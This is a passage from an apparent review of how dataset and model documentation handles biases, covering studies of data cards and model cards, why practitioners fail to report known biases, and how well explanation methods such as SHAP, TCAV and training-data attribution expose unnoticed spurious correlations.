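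Biases belong in a section called "Considerations for Using the Data", which made up only 2.1% of the text on the 100 most popular cards. (The paper's discussion also states that only about 2% of cards contain this section, but that must be a mistake, since 7.9% of even the least popular cards have all five sections.) When people wrote about biases, their two main topics were unbalanced groups, such as too few female speakers, and distortions from how they collected the data. Offensive material unrelated to the task was not a main topic.

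Model cards have similar gaps. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) checked a random sample of 378 model cards from July 2022. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. Developers sometimes copied the template's headings without filling in the sections, and about 30% of the cards had an empty section for training data.

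Later studies of the site used much larger samples. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards and found that limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the sections that developers completed least often. Pepe and colleagues concluded that model pages disclose little about datasets, biases or licences. Another study found an ethics section on 16.8% of 61,665 cards. The studies may have counted differently, so the large increase from 0.3% may not reflect a real improvement.

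Even a section on ethics may contain little information. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) read 265 model documents selected for discussing ethics. About 36% of the documents warned of biased output, but about 38% of the mentions of such bias named no group or kind of bias. The same sentence about how much research exists on bias in language models appeared in 21 documents. Gao and colleagues compare such warnings to disclaimers because developers can't act on them.

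About 19% of the 265 documents mentioned inappropriate content in the training data, a category that includes private information. The card for one image generator, for example, warned that its training data came from LAION-5B, "which contains adult, violent and sexual content". A developer who reads that warning can, for example, look up the audits of LAION. The share among all model documents must be much lower, because Gao and colleagues excluded those that did not discuss ethics.

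The way people collect data also affects what they document. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) applied 143 questions to the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices. Only a few datasets had documentation covering consent, privacy and harmful content. Makers who recorded people themselves or recruited volunteers and paid workers were more likely to address these topics than makers who copied material from the web. Scraped datasets are usually the largest, and their makers are the least likely to have looked at every item, so documentation tends to be least complete for the datasets most likely to contain unnoticed slurs.

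A completed field can also be wrong about part of a dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of multilingual datasets and found that some text its makers described as the work of native speakers was machine-translated from English. In one case, a single statement about the whole dataset hid the fact that the Swahili text met the makers' own standard for translation quality but the Hausa text did not.

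### Documentation of recent models

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 ethical requirements drawn mainly from published guidelines. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models popular on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten explained the quality of the training or test data, the process or the results. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the popular models' cards did. Puhlfürß and colleagues conclude that developers emphasise capability and reliability and neglect fairness.

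Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, suspected that studies of cards alone were missing information in other documents. They examined 26 models that can write computer code and followed the links from each card to technical papers, dataset cards and similar material, 77 documents in all. They then scored each model on 20 ethical topics. The score depends on five yes-or-no questions, which a language model answered for each document:

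1. Does the document mention the topic?
2. Does it do more than assert that the topic exists or that someone considered it?
3. Does it name a specific object, process or party?
4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it give something an outsider can check, such as a figure or a link?

The score is the number of consecutive yes answers, starting from the first question. For each topic, Xu and colleagues used the highest score among a model's documents. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 for the cards alone and 2.82 with the linked documents included. On fairness, it rose from 1.15 to 3.15. Earlier counts of what cards contain therefore understate what developers have published, though a reader has to open several documents to find it.

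Two of the topics matter here because they usually have little to do with writing code. On respect for people's philosophical and religious beliefs, every card scored 0, and the average rose to 1.62 when the linked documents were included. On culture, the average rose from 0.31 to 0.92. With the linked documents, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models both reached the top score of 5 for fairness, but Xu and colleagues found nothing about culture or religion for either model. This suggests that developers pay less attention to matters outside the task, although these topics cover more than bias in training data. A score of 5 means only that the information is specific and checkable, so a developer could earn it by documenting a serious bias in detail.

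The study also found gaps in the documentation of pretraining data, where out-of-scope biases are particularly likely. Seventeen of the 26 models had no datasets listed in Hugging Face's dataset field. Six instruction-tuned models did have datasets listed, but for five of them the list covered only later stages of training. Xu and colleagues could find the pretraining data for four of those five by following links back to an earlier model, sometimes through three steps.

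Links can also lead to the wrong information. The pages linked from two of Alibaba's Qwen models now describe a newer generation. The organisation behind StarCoder describes two generations on one page, though the first was trained only on permissively licensed code and the second also on code with no licence. Someone looking for biases in the first model's data could easily read about the second's instead.

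The leading laboratories publish long reports called system cards for their main models, but even a long report may give little detail about the data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, is more than a hundred pages long and includes tests for political and discriminatory bias in the models' answers. It describes the training data by source, such as public web pages, data from contractors and text that Anthropic generated itself, but doesn't list what those sources contain. Tests of answers are valuable for a general-purpose assistant, since almost any social bias could affect its work, but people who appear in the training data can't learn from these tests how the data describe them.

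The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators, suggests that disclosure is getting worse. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2025 edition also used different indicators and included more companies, which may explain part of the fall.

### Whether the duty to disclose has a limit

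Makers could not fulfil a duty to list every bias in a dataset, because there are endlessly many. CelebA's 40 labels alone form 780 pairs. If none of the labels were related, a standard statistical test at the 5% level would still flag about 39 pairs by chance, and with some 200,000 pictures it would also detect correlations too small to matter. A list of several hundred correlations would be tedious to write and would make it easy to miss that somebody had marked faces as unattractive. Gebru and colleagues also point out that finding biases often requires information about people's race or gender that the makers lack and may have good reason not to collect.

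This is a good argument against demanding a complete list, but makers should still disclose a bias they have already found, since describing it takes only a sentence or two. The data card limits the duty in this way by covering only known patterns.

Such a rule rewards makers who never look. The makers of Tiny Images could have honestly left that field blank. A fair rule would also require reasonable checks, judged by how much work they take and how serious the problem might be. For Tiny Images, inspecting a random sample of pictures would not have been very effective. If about one picture in 8,800 had an offensive label, a sample of 3,000 would have had a 71% chance of containing none, whereas searching the list of category names would have found the slurs at once.

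Dataset and model makers can also say what they did not check. Mitchell and colleagues advise developers who can't determine a risk to note that they considered it and that it remains unknown. Experts consulted by Pushkarna and colleagues thought such "known unknowns" were as important as known facts. In practice, people who were unsure of an answer often wrote "N/A", so readers can't tell whether the question did not apply, nobody had looked, or someone had looked and found nothing.

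The size of the check matters too. If the plant laboratory reads 3,000 random captions and finds no slurs, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one caption in 1,000 contains one. In a collection as large as LAION-400M, that rate would still allow for about 400,000 captions with slurs. "We found no slurs in 3,000 captions" is much more informative than "no known offensive content". Adding that nobody had checked captions in languages other than English would be better still.

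To keep documents readable, Pushkarna and colleagues recommend giving the detail in layers named after optical instruments. "Telescope" questions cover the overview, "periscope" questions cover facts about the particular dataset, and "microscope" questions cover the reasoning behind the makers' decisions. On the plant laboratory's data card, the first layer could state that some captions contain ethnic slurs. The second could give the number found, the search method and the languages covered. The third could explain why the laboratory kept the old folk names, what it did about the remarks on people, and which uses might be affected.

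A developer in a hurry could read only the first layer, the overview, while an auditor could read all three. The layers save less time for the people who write the documentation. Pushkarna and colleagues found that overview questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful. They found that detailed questions helped people judge risks but were the hardest to answer, because dataset makers had to explain decisions they had never put into words.

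## Why people who know of a bias may not report it

Datasheets and data cards can disclose a bias only if someone who knows about it writes it down. Suppose an engineer at the university laboratory notices several slurs while removing duplicate captions from the plant app's pretraining data. She says nothing, the laboratory publishes the dataset, and the company that makes the app never hears about the slurs. She could have many reasons for staying silent, and most of them don't involve bad intentions.

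The evidence on why people don't report a bias they know about comes mainly from interviews with people who build AI systems. These studies concern documentation in general, or biases that make a model work badly for some group. None was designed to find out why people don't report a bias unrelated to their task, though a few of the interviewees' answers nearly address this.

### The bias seems irrelevant

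For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the datasheet's 51 questions about a dataset they had recently used, and interviewed each person before and after. The participants mainly wanted documentation so they could check whether they had permission to use a dataset. They did not connect the questions with ethics until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once.

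One participant objected to the question most likely to reveal slurs in a dataset, which asks about content that might offend someone who views it directly. The participant said that no tool would supply the answer, and that answering it should not be standard practice because it depends so much on the dataset. This is the closest these interviews come to direct evidence on out-of-scope bias. It is only one person's opinion, and not an admission that the dataset contained anything offensive. But the participant was one of only two in the study who were preparing a dataset for publication, where strangers would most need the answer.

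Another question was whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Five participants answered "no" in some form, and others mentioned only restrictions in company policy or the law. Asked about possible harm from future uses, the participant who had objected to the question on offensive content replied that they "cannot predict the future". That is a fair answer, but an engineer who has already found slurs in a dataset can report them without predicting how it will be used.

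People who look for bias usually look for it in a model's results. For *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases* (2020), Law, Du and colleagues interviewed 11 people who train models at a large technology company. Four described fairness problems, and seven described models that worked badly on some part of the data without raising fairness concerns, such as a program that sorted customers into the wrong marketing groups. The interviewers steered the conversation towards predictions that disadvantage a subgroup, so a slur in a caption was unlikely to come up.

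Practitioners also tend to judge data by how well the finished system performs, so an out-of-scope bias, which leaves that performance unchanged, gives them no sign of a problem. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation methods and 22 studies of documentation in practice. They report that practitioners often misunderstand how bias could affect their work, and so wrongly write that it is not relevant. People can also know all about a variable and still disagree about whether it matters, as scikit-learn's developers did over the Boston data.

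### Nobody's job, and no box on the form

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Most worked in areas where mistakes can seriously hurt people, such as health care and road safety. The title quotes one of them. New models led to publications and jobs, while careful work on data was hard to track and rarely rewarded. One of Heger and colleagues' participants made a similar point, saying, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

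Neglecting data can cause a "data cascade", in which a problem with the data leads to further problems later. In the study by Sambasivan and colleagues, 92% of participants had experienced at least one data cascade, and 20.8% had experienced one caused by poor documentation. A robotics team, for example, lost four months of medical data because details were missing and collaborators had changed the format.

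Losses like these give a team some reason to keep better records. One team in the study by Heger and colleagues began recording where its data came from after building a model and then finding that nobody had documented the source of the dataset. The slurs in the plant captions would never cause the laboratory such a loss, so the incentive to report an out-of-scope bias is probably even weaker than these studies suggest.

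The incentive can be weak even for people whose job is to look for demeaning content. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports interviews with 12 people who measure how systems based on large language models stereotype, demean or ignore social groups. Two felt less commercial pressure to measure these harms than to measure others, such as differences in the quality of service. Some said colleagues thought demeaning output was too unlikely to be worth measuring. Others found that colleagues did not value a measurement if nobody knew how to fix the problem. The study is relevant here because a system can demean people while doing its main task well, but it concerns systems' outputs, not their training data.

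People may also leave out a bias because the form doesn't ask about it. If the engineer's laboratory asks her only for the dataset's size, source and accuracy, she can answer every question truthfully without mentioning the slurs. A better form helps only if people read it. Heger and colleagues' participants mostly answered the opening part of each question and ignored the request for details that followed, and one thought "one liner" answers would be enough.

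Missing information makes work for whoever uses the data next. For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who work with voice data or similar recordings and examined the documentation of nine voice datasets. One interviewee said the information needed to balance a dataset, for example by gender, was sometimes buried deep in the data and sometimes missing.

### Complaints, lawsuits and personal costs

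Being honest about data can make researchers' work look worse than a rival's. In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) examined 200 papers that applied machine learning, 45 of which used new data labelled by people. About two-thirds of those 45 gave too little information to answer more than half of the team's questions about the labelling.

The team then admitted that they had "certainly felt the temptation" to leave out details that would reduce confidence in their own study, such as how often their labellers agreed. They did not say they had given in to it, but they felt it even though they had just counted such omissions in other researchers' papers. They pointed out that researchers who are unusually open about their data expose themselves to criticism that less open researchers avoid.

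Besides criticism, a company may face legal risk if it records a bias. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. An internal note about the slurs could become evidence that the company knew about them, whereas an engineer's private suspicion leaves no record. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that practitioners could plausibly worry about legal and public relations risks if outsiders saw their records, but this is their conjecture, not a finding from the studies they reviewed.

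Fear of blame can also encourage people to keep records. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study didn't want engineers to be afraid of being "hauled up in front of a disciplinary committee" over a mistake with data, and hoped that datasheets would give them more confidence. Such fear gives engineers a good reason to record that they had permission to use a dataset, but a much weaker reason to record that it contains slurs.

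Some people are not free to report what they know. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* reports that many people approached for interviews declined because of non-disclosure agreements or other confidentiality worries, and that some participants refused to answer certain questions. Interviews therefore probably understate how often companies keep known problems secret, since the people who know most may be the least able to talk.

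An engineer who is free to report a bias may still decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Reporting the slurs could delay the release, annoy her colleagues and leave her to clean the captions herself. Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners often have little influence over their organisation's goals and deadlines. In one study they reviewed, staff understood that racial identity is complicated, but the organisation still recorded race as a set of separate categories. Someone who expects a report to change nothing has little reason to accept even a small inconvenience. The interviews are better evidence of this lack of influence than of retaliation against people who speak up.

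### When the party that knows has different interests

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but knows more and wants something different. For example, a builder knows whether the pipes behind a new wall are sound, but the homeowner doesn't. If good pipes are expensive and nobody will open the wall for ten years, the builder may be tempted to use bad ones and say nothing.

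Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, apply this idea to algorithms that make decisions about people. The agents are the public bodies and private firms that design or use the algorithms, and the principal is the public. A private lender counts as an agent because laws, such as those against discrimination, give it duties to the public. Disclosure exposes the lender to lawsuits, bad publicity and competition, while much of the benefit goes to other people. The lender therefore tends to disclose too little, even if nobody there intends harm.

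The same reasoning applies to the plant app. Suppose that disclosing the slurs would cost the company $20,000 in legal advice and complaints and earn it $5,000 worth of goodwill, but would save $100,000 for a second company that is about to use the captions in a program that describes photographs to blind people. Disclosure would leave the two companies $85,000 better off together but the first company $15,000 worse off, so the first company will stay silent if it considers only its own accounts. These figures leave out the woman whose photograph has a slur in its caption, although she may have the strongest claim to know.

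A similar problem can arise inside an organisation. The head of the laboratory might want to hear about the slurs before publishing the dataset, but the engineer would bear most of the negative consequences of reporting them. Cofone and Strandburg write about the relationship between organisations and the public, so this extends their argument.

Decision-makers often defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would let people game the system or let competitors learn trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these risks are sometimes real, but argue that decision-makers have an incentive to exaggerate them. Both defences are especially weak for an out-of-scope bias. Knowing that the app's captions contain slurs doesn't help a hiker trick it into misnaming a flower, and a competitor learns almost nothing from it about how to build a better app.

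However, Cofone and Strandburg's proposed test for suspicious secrecy would not detect the slurs. It starts with an algorithm's error profile, which shows how often the algorithm wrongly favours or wrongly rejects people in each group. Large differences between groups would create a presumption that the decision-maker must disclose more, unless it can justify them. The plant app is equally accurate for everyone, so its error profile would not raise suspicion. The company might not even count as an agent of the public on their account, because naming flowers is very different from deciding who gets a loan or a job. Their account explains well why a company would keep quiet about an out-of-scope bias it knows of, but error profiles can't reveal that silence. Disclosing the characteristics of the training data, which they also recommend, would be more useful.

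Many of Heger and colleagues' participants seem not to have noticed that there was anything ethical to disclose, so different interests can't explain every failure to report a bias.

### Good reasons to say less

Protecting people's privacy can be a good reason not to look for a bias. One practitioner whom Law and colleagues interviewed could have checked a model for bias by buying demographic information that customers had not offered themselves. The practitioner's team decided against it, partly because the information was sensitive and partly because much of it turned out to be wrong.

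Privacy can also justify leaving details out of a report. Prabhu and Birhane withheld information that could have again exposed the women in ImageNet's voyeuristic pictures. But protecting people's identities doesn't justify hiding the problem. The engineer can report how many captions contain slurs, and in which languages, without reprinting the captions or linking to the photographs.

Uncertainty is another legitimate reason for caution. Winecoff and Bogen report that some practitioners feel unqualified to speculate about the effects of many possible uses. Others worry that a list of ethical concerns will give readers a false sense of security. In a study of explanations for lay people, one expert advised against showing users known issues. These concerns are reasons to describe a bias carefully and to say what nobody has checked, but they don't justify keeping quiet about slurs someone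 has already seen in the data, at least with the developers who will use it.

### Four kinds of silence

If the laboratory's datasheet doesn't mention slurs, a reader can't tell why. Perhaps nobody looked for them. The blame for not looking depends on how easy the check would have been and how likely it was to find something, and it falls mainly on the people who decided how much time to spend on the data. The makers of Tiny Images could have searched their list of nouns in an afternoon, so they had much less excuse than a team that would have had to buy private information about its customers.

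Someone may also see the problem without recognising it. The engineer might read a slur in a language she doesn't know, or mistake an offensive folk name for an ordinary plant name. She deserves little blame for an honest mistake, but the laboratory may deserve some if it didn't ask anyone who could have spotted the problem. Sambasivan and colleagues found that computer science courses rarely taught people how to collect or document data, so universities share responsibility for this kind of ignorance.

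Someone who recognises slurs in a dataset may never record them. She may mention them at a meeting, where everyone agrees that somebody should deal with them, and then change jobs. One of Heger and colleagues' participants pointed out that when someone leaves a team, whatever they never wrote down is lost. Failing to record a known bias is careless, but an employer that gives its staff neither the time nor a place to do so is at least as much to blame.

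Finally, she or her manager may know about the slurs, have the chance to report them, and decide not to. They are most responsible in this case, especially if they answer "no" when the datasheet asks about offensive content, because that answer is a lie, not just an omission. A manager who orders others to keep quiet is more to blame than a junior engineer who does so because she fears for her job. A non-disclosure agreement may excuse her for not telling the public, but not for failing to tell her manager.

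Interviews probably reveal haste and ignorance better than deliberate concealment, because people admit to being busy much more easily than to hiding something. Interviews therefore can't show how common each reason for not reporting a bias is.

### What has been tried

Good documentation seems to help the people who read it. Heger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Boyd gave data scientists and engineers a dataset and an imagined use for it, then asked them to think aloud. Those who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often. According to Winecoff and Bogen, however, many participants without a datasheet recognised similar problems once the researcher prompted them, and both groups struggled to decide what to do. Boyd wrote the datasheet herself, so the experiment doesn't show that a dataset's makers would write an equally frank one.

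Prompting people while they work may produce better records than asking them to fill in a form afterwards. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a tool that nudges data scientists to consider the parts of a model card as they develop a model. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners who had to use a separate documentation tool made more errors and noted fewer ethical considerations than those who could document within their usual tools.

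Medicine has used mandatory checklists for longer. Many medical journals require authors who review earlier studies to complete a 27-item checklist called PRISMA. Geiger and colleagues describe two assessments of it. One combined 57 studies and found that authors reported more of the listed details after PRISMA appeared, but for nine of the items, fewer than 67% of papers reported the required information. The other found that the improvement was mostly in the listed details, and that authors who complied fully with PRISMA had stopped reporting other relevant details. A mandatory datasheet that asked about offensive content might therefore lead people to report more slurs, but it could also make them less likely to mention a bias that no question covers.

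Automation could make it less work to look for biases. Ten of the 11 practitioners Law and colleagues interviewed wanted tools to detect biases automatically. A program can easily search captions for known slurs, although it will miss new ones and flag some innocent words. It cannot show why the laboratory kept the captions. Heger and colleagues warn that automating documentation works against one of its purposes, which is to make people think about their data.

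Sambasivan and colleagues recommend that employers count data documentation towards promotion and that conferences require it of papers. These proposals address the lack of reward directly, but they are untested. The details of any reward would matter, because in a few of the projects the researchers studied, high payments for collecting data led people to gather too much of some kinds of data, which skewed the dataset. A laboratory that paid its engineers for each bias they reported might similarly receive a long list of trivial ones.

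## Whether explanation methods reveal a bias nobody is looking for

A program can compute an explanation from a finished model, so explanations don't depend on anyone choosing to report a bias. If the engineer at the laboratory says nothing about the slurs, a developer at the plant app's company might still notice something odd about the model. But the developer has to choose which outputs to explain and recognise a fault, and both are harder when nobody suspects a particular bias.

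Most experiments on this question use spurious correlations that affect a model's task, such as tags on X-rays. They are still relevant to out-of-scope bias because some test what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for.

### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. For photographs, programs usually display the scores as a heat map. If the app identifies a flower as wild carrot, for example, the map might be brightest over the white flower heads.

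Concept activation measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) presents a well-known version called TCAV. To test for fences, a developer collects pictures with fences and trains a simple classifier to distinguish them from other pictures using the model's internal activity. The classifier provides a direction in that activity that represents "fence". TCAV then measures whether shifting the activity in that direction makes the answer "wild carrot" more likely.

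The third kind ranks training examples by their influence on an output. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) defines an example's influence as the change in the model's loss, a measure of its error, after retraining without that example. If leaving out one photograph raises the loss on a hiker's picture from 0.20 to 0.23, that photograph's influence is 0.03. Retraining for every example would take too much computation, so programs estimate the influence.

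A bias that never affects an output cannot appear in a correct explanation of that output. If the slurs in the captions have no effect on the species names, no heat map will show them, and leaving them out of training would not change the names. A ranking of training examples could still include a slur by chance, because it shows people the examples themselves. But if one caption in 1,000 contains a slur, and slurs don't affect the ranking, the top ten examples will include one only about 1% of the time.

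### How a score of zero can hide a bias

Even a bias that can affect the output may be missing from the explanations a developer looks at. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, present SHAP, a popular attribution method. SHAP starts from the model's average output and adds the features of an input one at a time. A feature's score is the resulting change in the expected output, averaged over every order in which the program could add the features. For a linear model with independent features, this comes to

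$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i]),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ its value in this input and $\mathrm{E}[x_i]$ its average value.

Suppose a simple plant app decides whether a flower is wild carrot from two features, white petals and wire fences, with weights of 2 and 3. The fence weight is left over from pretraining, and fine-tuning didn't change it because none of the fine-tuning pictures contained a fence. Each explanation scores a feature by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its average. The fence feature is 0 in all the company's pictures, so its average is 0 and its score for those pictures is always 3 × (0 − 0) = 0. A developer could read thousands of these explanations without learning that the model reacts to fences. When a hiker photographs a flower through a fence, the score rises to 3 × (1 − 0) = 3.

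The result depends on which pictures the developer averages over. If 10% of them contained fences, the score for a picture without one would be 3 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.3, which might make a careful developer curious. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) also considers a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features. That version gives the same result when the feature is always 0, because a constant isn't correlated with anything.

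The gradient, a simpler kind of attribution, measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly. In the two-feature app, it is 3 for any picture, so it would reveal the weight. But a real network takes in thousands of pixels rather than a single "fence" feature, and its response to a slight change in each pixel may not reliably indicate how it responds to a whole fence.

In more complicated models, a feature can have a score of zero for other reasons. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Suppose a model has one feature, $x$, and its output is $x(1-x)$. The output at $x = 1$ is 0, the same as at a baseline of $x = 0$, so the feature's score must be 0, even though lowering $x$ to 0.5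 would raise the output to 0.25.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, such scores can be no better than guessing for telling whether a model is sensitive to a feature. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and watching the output. This works well, but a developer must first think of the feature to test, such as fences.

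### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. The researchers tested whether explanations would help her discover this.

The experiments used real hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone development, real knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. One category in each dataset carried an added artificial signal, either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the signal marked children who had not reached puberty, so a model could learn to classify them by the tag instead of the bones.

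To check what a model had learned, they took pictures that it had placed in other categories and added the signal. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the marked category, and normal if fewer than 10% did so for any signal. They then made three comparisons:

1. For a known signal, they compared a spurious model's explanation of a picture containing the signal with an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal.
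2. For an unknown signal, they compared spurious and normal models' explanations of pictures without the signal. If these look alike, they give the user no warning.
3. For false alarms, they compared the two models' explanations of pictures with the signal. If these look alike, a user may wrongly conclude that the normal model relies on it.

For heat maps, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 counted as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. With tagged hand X-rays, the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the first comparison, so the heat maps did pick out the tag. They also tended to pick it out when the model ignored it. Normal models' heat maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map of the tag alone, which could lead a developer to reject a sound model.

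Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not reveal an unknown tag, but their similarity scores only weakly support this. On pictures without the tag, the spurious and normal models' heat maps differed considerably, with similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. However, a developer usually has one model and no normal model to compare it with, so she wouldn't know that its heat maps ought to look different.

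TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, TCAV showed no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. It raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. In the rankings, a picture containing the signal brought up more training pictures that contained it, but the user had to choose such a picture first. The training pictures also came from the expected category, so a user who didn't know about the signal might find the ranking reassuring.

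Blur was the hardest signal to detect. Heat maps did not reliably indicate it, and TCAV detected it poorly even when the researchers tested for it directly. One reason may be that a heat map shows which parts of an image influence a model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights the background, the model could be relying on the blur, the grass or the colour of the sky.

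The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely not fit to recommend) to 5 (definitely fit). They warned one group about possible spurious signals. The unwarned group gave a spurious model a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with the predictions alone. In the warned group, only the people using TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2.

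The explanations therefore had some effect on people who had received no warning. With heat maps or TCAV, they gave normal models a median rating of 4 and spurious ones a 3. But a 3 might not stop a hospital from using a faulty model. People who saw training examples gave both kinds of model a 3, so that method made them warier without helping them tell the models apart.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging experiment with models that recognise emotions in speech, one of which was trained on data with planted coughs. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the paper, this would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it, which is plausible because a cough stands out among words. However, the developer would have to pick a recording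 with a cough, and the model trained on the original data also gave the cough some importance.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations can contain information about a spurious signal even when people can't see it. They also object that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. When they applied the comparison for unknown signals to invented heat maps, pure noise scored 0.996 and ideal maps 0.991, so the measure hardly distinguished useless explanations from perfect ones.

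Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. They trained networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes and used three artificial signals: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

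All three kinds of explanation did better than guessing. On flat shapes, heat maps scored 0.72 to 0.83, influential training examples 0.80 to 0.89 and concepts 0.71 to 0.74. On three-dimensional shapes, heat maps scored at least 0.98, but the other two kinds mostly did worse than on flat shapes. The heat maps scored almost as well on pictures that had no signal and didn't belong to the marked category. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

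The two papers are compatible, since one is mainly about what users can notice and the other about what information the explanations contain. But the signal in the second paper is "unknown" only in the sense that it need not appear in the picture. The tester must still know what it is and have many networks with and without it to train the classifier. The plant company would have to train perhaps 100 models on the original captions and 100 on captions without slurs. If it already suspected the slurs and had the captions, it could search the captions for them.

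Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a related tool for decisions about people. The tool predicts a protected attribute, such as gender, from the SHAP scores of a model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. This can uncover a bias even when the model accepts the same share of each group, but the auditor has to name the attribute beforehand.

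### Tracing an output to the training data

Ranking training examples is much harder for large language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that existing methods work poorly on models with so many parameters, and proposes using a model's internal representations instead. This approach can trace unwanted behaviour to particular documents, and even to phrases within them.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start with a text that the model has written. They adjust the model slightly to make that text more or less likely, and measure how the loss on each training example changes. They still call data attribution in general a fundamental and open problem.

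A document may resemble an output without having influenced it. *DataDignity* (2026) tests for this by training models further on invented encyclopedia articles. The test collection also includes articles on the same topics that lack the facts needed to answer a question. This matters for bias because a document that merely mentions a group of people could easily look like the source of an insult about them.

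These methods start from an output that somebody wants to explain. They could help an auditor who has seen a chatbot insult someone, but the plant app gives only the names of species, so it may never produce a suspicious output to trace. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how much it helps with decisions about pretraining. Developers would then use it before anyone complained. But developers who wanted only better performance would have no reason to single out a bias that doesn't affect it.

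Perhaps few practitioners use these methods. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 10 practitioners, none of whom used them, although the idea appealed to them. One developer thought a single training example from a large dataset was unlikely to be informative and would rather see information about whole collections. A doctor was curious about training data but had no time to look at it.

### Looking for unexpected associations

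Some newer tools don't require the user to name a bias. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for associations in models that match pictures with text. The user chooses a search term and a collection of pictures. One program writes a caption for each picture, and another lists the things the captions mention. The tool then checks which of these things appear more or less often in the model's top search results than in the whole collection.

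When the researchers searched a collection of faces for "person", the share of Asian women in one model's top results was 18.7 percentage points higher than in the whole collection. Of 15 associations they could check in a second collection, 14 went in the same direction. Nobody had set the tool to examine race or smiling, though the researchers chose to search faces.

The captioning program may be biased too. If it mentions a smile in 80% of the pictures that contain one and in 10% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 percentage points will appear as (0.8 − 0.1) × 20 = 14 points, which understates the difference but preserves its direction. This assumes that the program makes errors at the same rates in the top results as elsewhere. The tool also can't find anything that the captions never mention, and it doesn't determine whether an association is harmful.

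*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines the data instead of a model's outputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to correspond to a concept that people can name, such as mentions of dogs. The researchers run texts through a language model and look for concepts that often occur together even though their descriptions have little in common.

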